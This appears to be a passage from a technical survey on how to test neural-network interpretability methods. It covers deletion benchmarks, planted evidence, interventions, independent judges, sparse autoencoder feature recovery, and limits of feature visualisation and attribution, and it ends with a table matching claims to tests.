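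The shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as when the missing pixels form the outline of a heron and a retrained network recognises the bird from that outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, designed a test called ROAD to reduce this leak. It needs no retraining and saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. But blurring helped on ROAD too, in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

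### Deletion without labels

An autoencoder has no classification accuracy, so researchers can instead measure how far its code moves, as in the latent-shift test, or retrain it on masked pictures and measure the reconstruction error. If they compare the output with the masked picture, the error may fall even when the mask removed the most important pixels, because a blank region is easy to copy. Comparing the output with the original picture avoids this problem, but the error then depends on how well the visible pixels predict the missing ones, which is a property of the pictures and not of the encoder under study.

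ROAR can be used on a recurrent network with labelled data, as on any classifier, but it requires many training runs. An alternative is to train a second network on histories with gaps, as Pandey and colleagues did. This network needs training only once, provided that the test deletes about as many steps as the training did (5 per cent in their case). The same design should work for recurrent networks.

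Deleting an input is hardest to define for a GAN's noise vector, because no value of an entry means "absent". Researchers can only compare the effects of different values.

### Planting the answer

The arithmetic tasks for LSTMs and the grids with planted blocks avoid deletion by using data in which researchers know where the evidence is, but researchers still don't know how the network uses that evidence. Suppose two cells both contain 1 for one class and −1 for the other. One network may use only the first cell, another only the second, and a third could average them. All three classify perfectly, but the correct map is different for each.

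Yona and Greenfeld say their test is valid only if a network has to use one object and ignore the other to reach high accuracy, because that is how they knew the correct maps. Their network for pairs of photographs reached about 77 per cent accuracy, so the correct map is less certain for the pairs it got wrong.

Planting a fault in an anomaly detector's input has the same weakness. The researcher knows which value is wrong but not how the autoencoder arrived at its reconstruction error, and two equally good autoencoders can have high reconstruction error on different features.

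Sparse autoencoders allow a stricter test, because researchers can build activations directly from known features, without a network, and check how many of those features the autoencoder recovers. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 entries from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs captured 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

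When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while a related design called BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. BatchTopK still captured about 67 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

### What an intervention can establish

Setting an internal variable to a chosen value shows directly what that value does to the output, but not whether the variable normally has that effect. Suppose a network computes $y = h_1 + 10h_2$, and $h_2$ is zero for every ordinary input. Setting $h_2$ to 1 raises the output by 10, although $h_2$ never contributes to the output on ordinary inputs. An intervention can also make a variable that matters look irrelevant. If $y$ is the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and both equal 1, setting $h_1$ to 0 changes nothing, because $h_2$ still equals 1.

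An intervention is more informative if it sets a variable to a value that the variable takes on real inputs in a similar context. Copying the value from another real input ensures that it is possible, but not that it fits with the other variables. For example, a GAN did not draw doors in the sky when its door units were set to normal values there, which did not fit the surroundings. Testing groups of units as well as single ones can reveal backups such as $h_2$.

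A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model uses the edited feature. Korznikov and colleagues scored sparse autoencoders on how well their features support precise edits to a language model. Restricted versions, whose feature directions were partly random, scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72. A large set of partly random directions can apparently provide enough control for this benchmark. Without the comparison, 0.72 might have looked like evidence that training had found features the model uses.

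### When one classifier picks and scores a direction

Tests of generators often need a classifier to recognise attributes such as a smile. If the same classifier both selects a latent direction and evaluates it, the evaluation is circular. Suppose a classifier has learned to label faces as smiling whenever it detects visible teeth, and a researcher uses it to choose between two directions. The researcher moves 100 unsmiling faces along each direction and counts how many the classifier now labels as smiling.

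| Direction | Smiles, according to the first classifier | Smiles, according to a second classifier | Smiles, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: makes the face smile | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| B: opens the mouth | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first classifier selects direction B and then gives it a success rate of 90 per cent. At least 80 of those 90 successes are the classifier's own errors. More test faces wouldn't help, because the classifier would make the same mistake on them.

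An independent judge helps, provided it makes different errors from the first classifier. A second classifier trained on the same badly labelled photographs might also mistake teeth for a smile. People are slower but less likely to make that mistake.

Comparing B with a random direction doesn't reveal the problem, because B easily outperforms it. Random controls are useful for identifying tests that almost anything would pass. For example, when Bau and colleagues removed 20 random units from a GAN, picture quality hardly changed, which showed that removing just any 20 units doesn't reduce artefacts.

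Testing a direction on new samples guards against mistaking a chance result for a real effect. Suppose none of 500 directions affects smiling, so each face's smile score is equally likely to rise or fall. If a researcher tries every direction on 20 faces, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will raise the score on 16 or more of them. On 20 new faces, that direction should raise the score on about 10.

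An explanation method and its test can also share a procedure. The test of GRAIL, for example, filled gaps in a time series with the same kind of generated replacements that GRAIL uses.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) combined new samples with independent judges. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and checked whether the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. A description can therefore fit all of the strongest examples it was based on and still cover many texts that don't activate the feature.

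The new texts that failed to activate the feature might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people rate some of them. They mixed these with real activating texts and with texts written for other features, without telling the raters which was which. The raters found 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, close to the 83 per cent for real activating texts. They rated every text written for another feature as weakly related or unrelated. The method covers only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, those that were common enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples.

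### Synthesised pictures that mislead

Activation maximisation shows what would activate a unit most strongly, which may have little to do with how the unit responds to real photographs. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered image classifiers so that the synthesised picture for a unit showed a pattern of their choice, while the unit's response to photographs barely changed. One method adds a small circuit that distinguishes synthesised pictures from photographs and sends the unit a different signal for each.

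Somebody has to build such a circuit deliberately, but the researchers also found that unaltered networks process synthesised pictures differently from photographs. They proved that a synthesised picture can be a reliable guide to a unit only under strong assumptions about the function the unit computes.

Collecting the real inputs that activate a unit avoids this problem. For a GAN, researchers can collect the generator's own unaltered pictures instead. Similarly, a search for fixed points in a recurrent network could settle on a hidden state that the network never reaches. Researchers can check for this by measuring how far the result is from hidden states that occur on real text.

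Real examples also helped people predict a unit's response better than synthesised pictures did. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time after studying synthesised pictures and 92 per cent after studying photographs that activated the unit. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

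In a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants had to predict which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. They got about two thirds right with either kind of picture and 60 per cent right with none, so the pictures helped only a little. Both experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well people can interpret a unit in a recurrent network or a GAN.

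### What complete attributions can't determine

Even when an attribution is computed exactly, it may not show how the output responds to a small change in the input. For example, suppose two functions of one input have a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. Both change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $x$ above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

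Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A user who relies on the attributions may do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The theorem assumes that the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. It also assumes the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that bend between the baseline and the input, as neural networks can.

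The theorem applies only to inferences from the attributions alone, so a user who also knows that the model is nearly linear can infer more. It doesn't cover plain gradients, because they lack completeness, and in this example they give the right answer for both functions. It does apply to integrated gradients for an autoencoder's code or a recurrent network's risk score, because it doesn't depend on class labels.

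Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the exact question, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a lower temperature reading would stop an alarm can lower the reading and run the detector again.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on the claim as much as on the model.

| Model | Claim | Suitable test | Precaution |
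|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | These pixels raised the class score | Deletion with realistic replacements | Compare with a random ranking, random blocks and an edge detector |
| Encoder of an autoencoder | These pixels determined the code | Distance the code moves after masking | Use a different replacement from the attribution's baseline |
| Autoencoder as anomaly detector | This sensor caused the alarm | Planted faults | Repeat with several autoencoders and kinds of fault |
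| Recurrent network | This time step mattered | Deletion, using a second network trained with gaps | Check that both networks give similar predictions |
| Recurrent network | This unit stores the subject's number | Intervention with values from real sentences | Test other units and groups of units |
| GAN or diffusion model | This unit or feature produces trees | Switching it on and off within its normal range | Compare with random units and use a second segmenter or human raters |
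| GAN or variational autoencoder | This direction changes only the smile | Traversals from new codes | Use a judge that played no part in choosing the direction |
| Language model | These prompt words led to the answer | Removing the words and generating a new answer | Score the change with a different measure from the one being explained |
| Sparse autoencoder | This feature reflects something the model learned | The same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights | Check the feature on new inputs |
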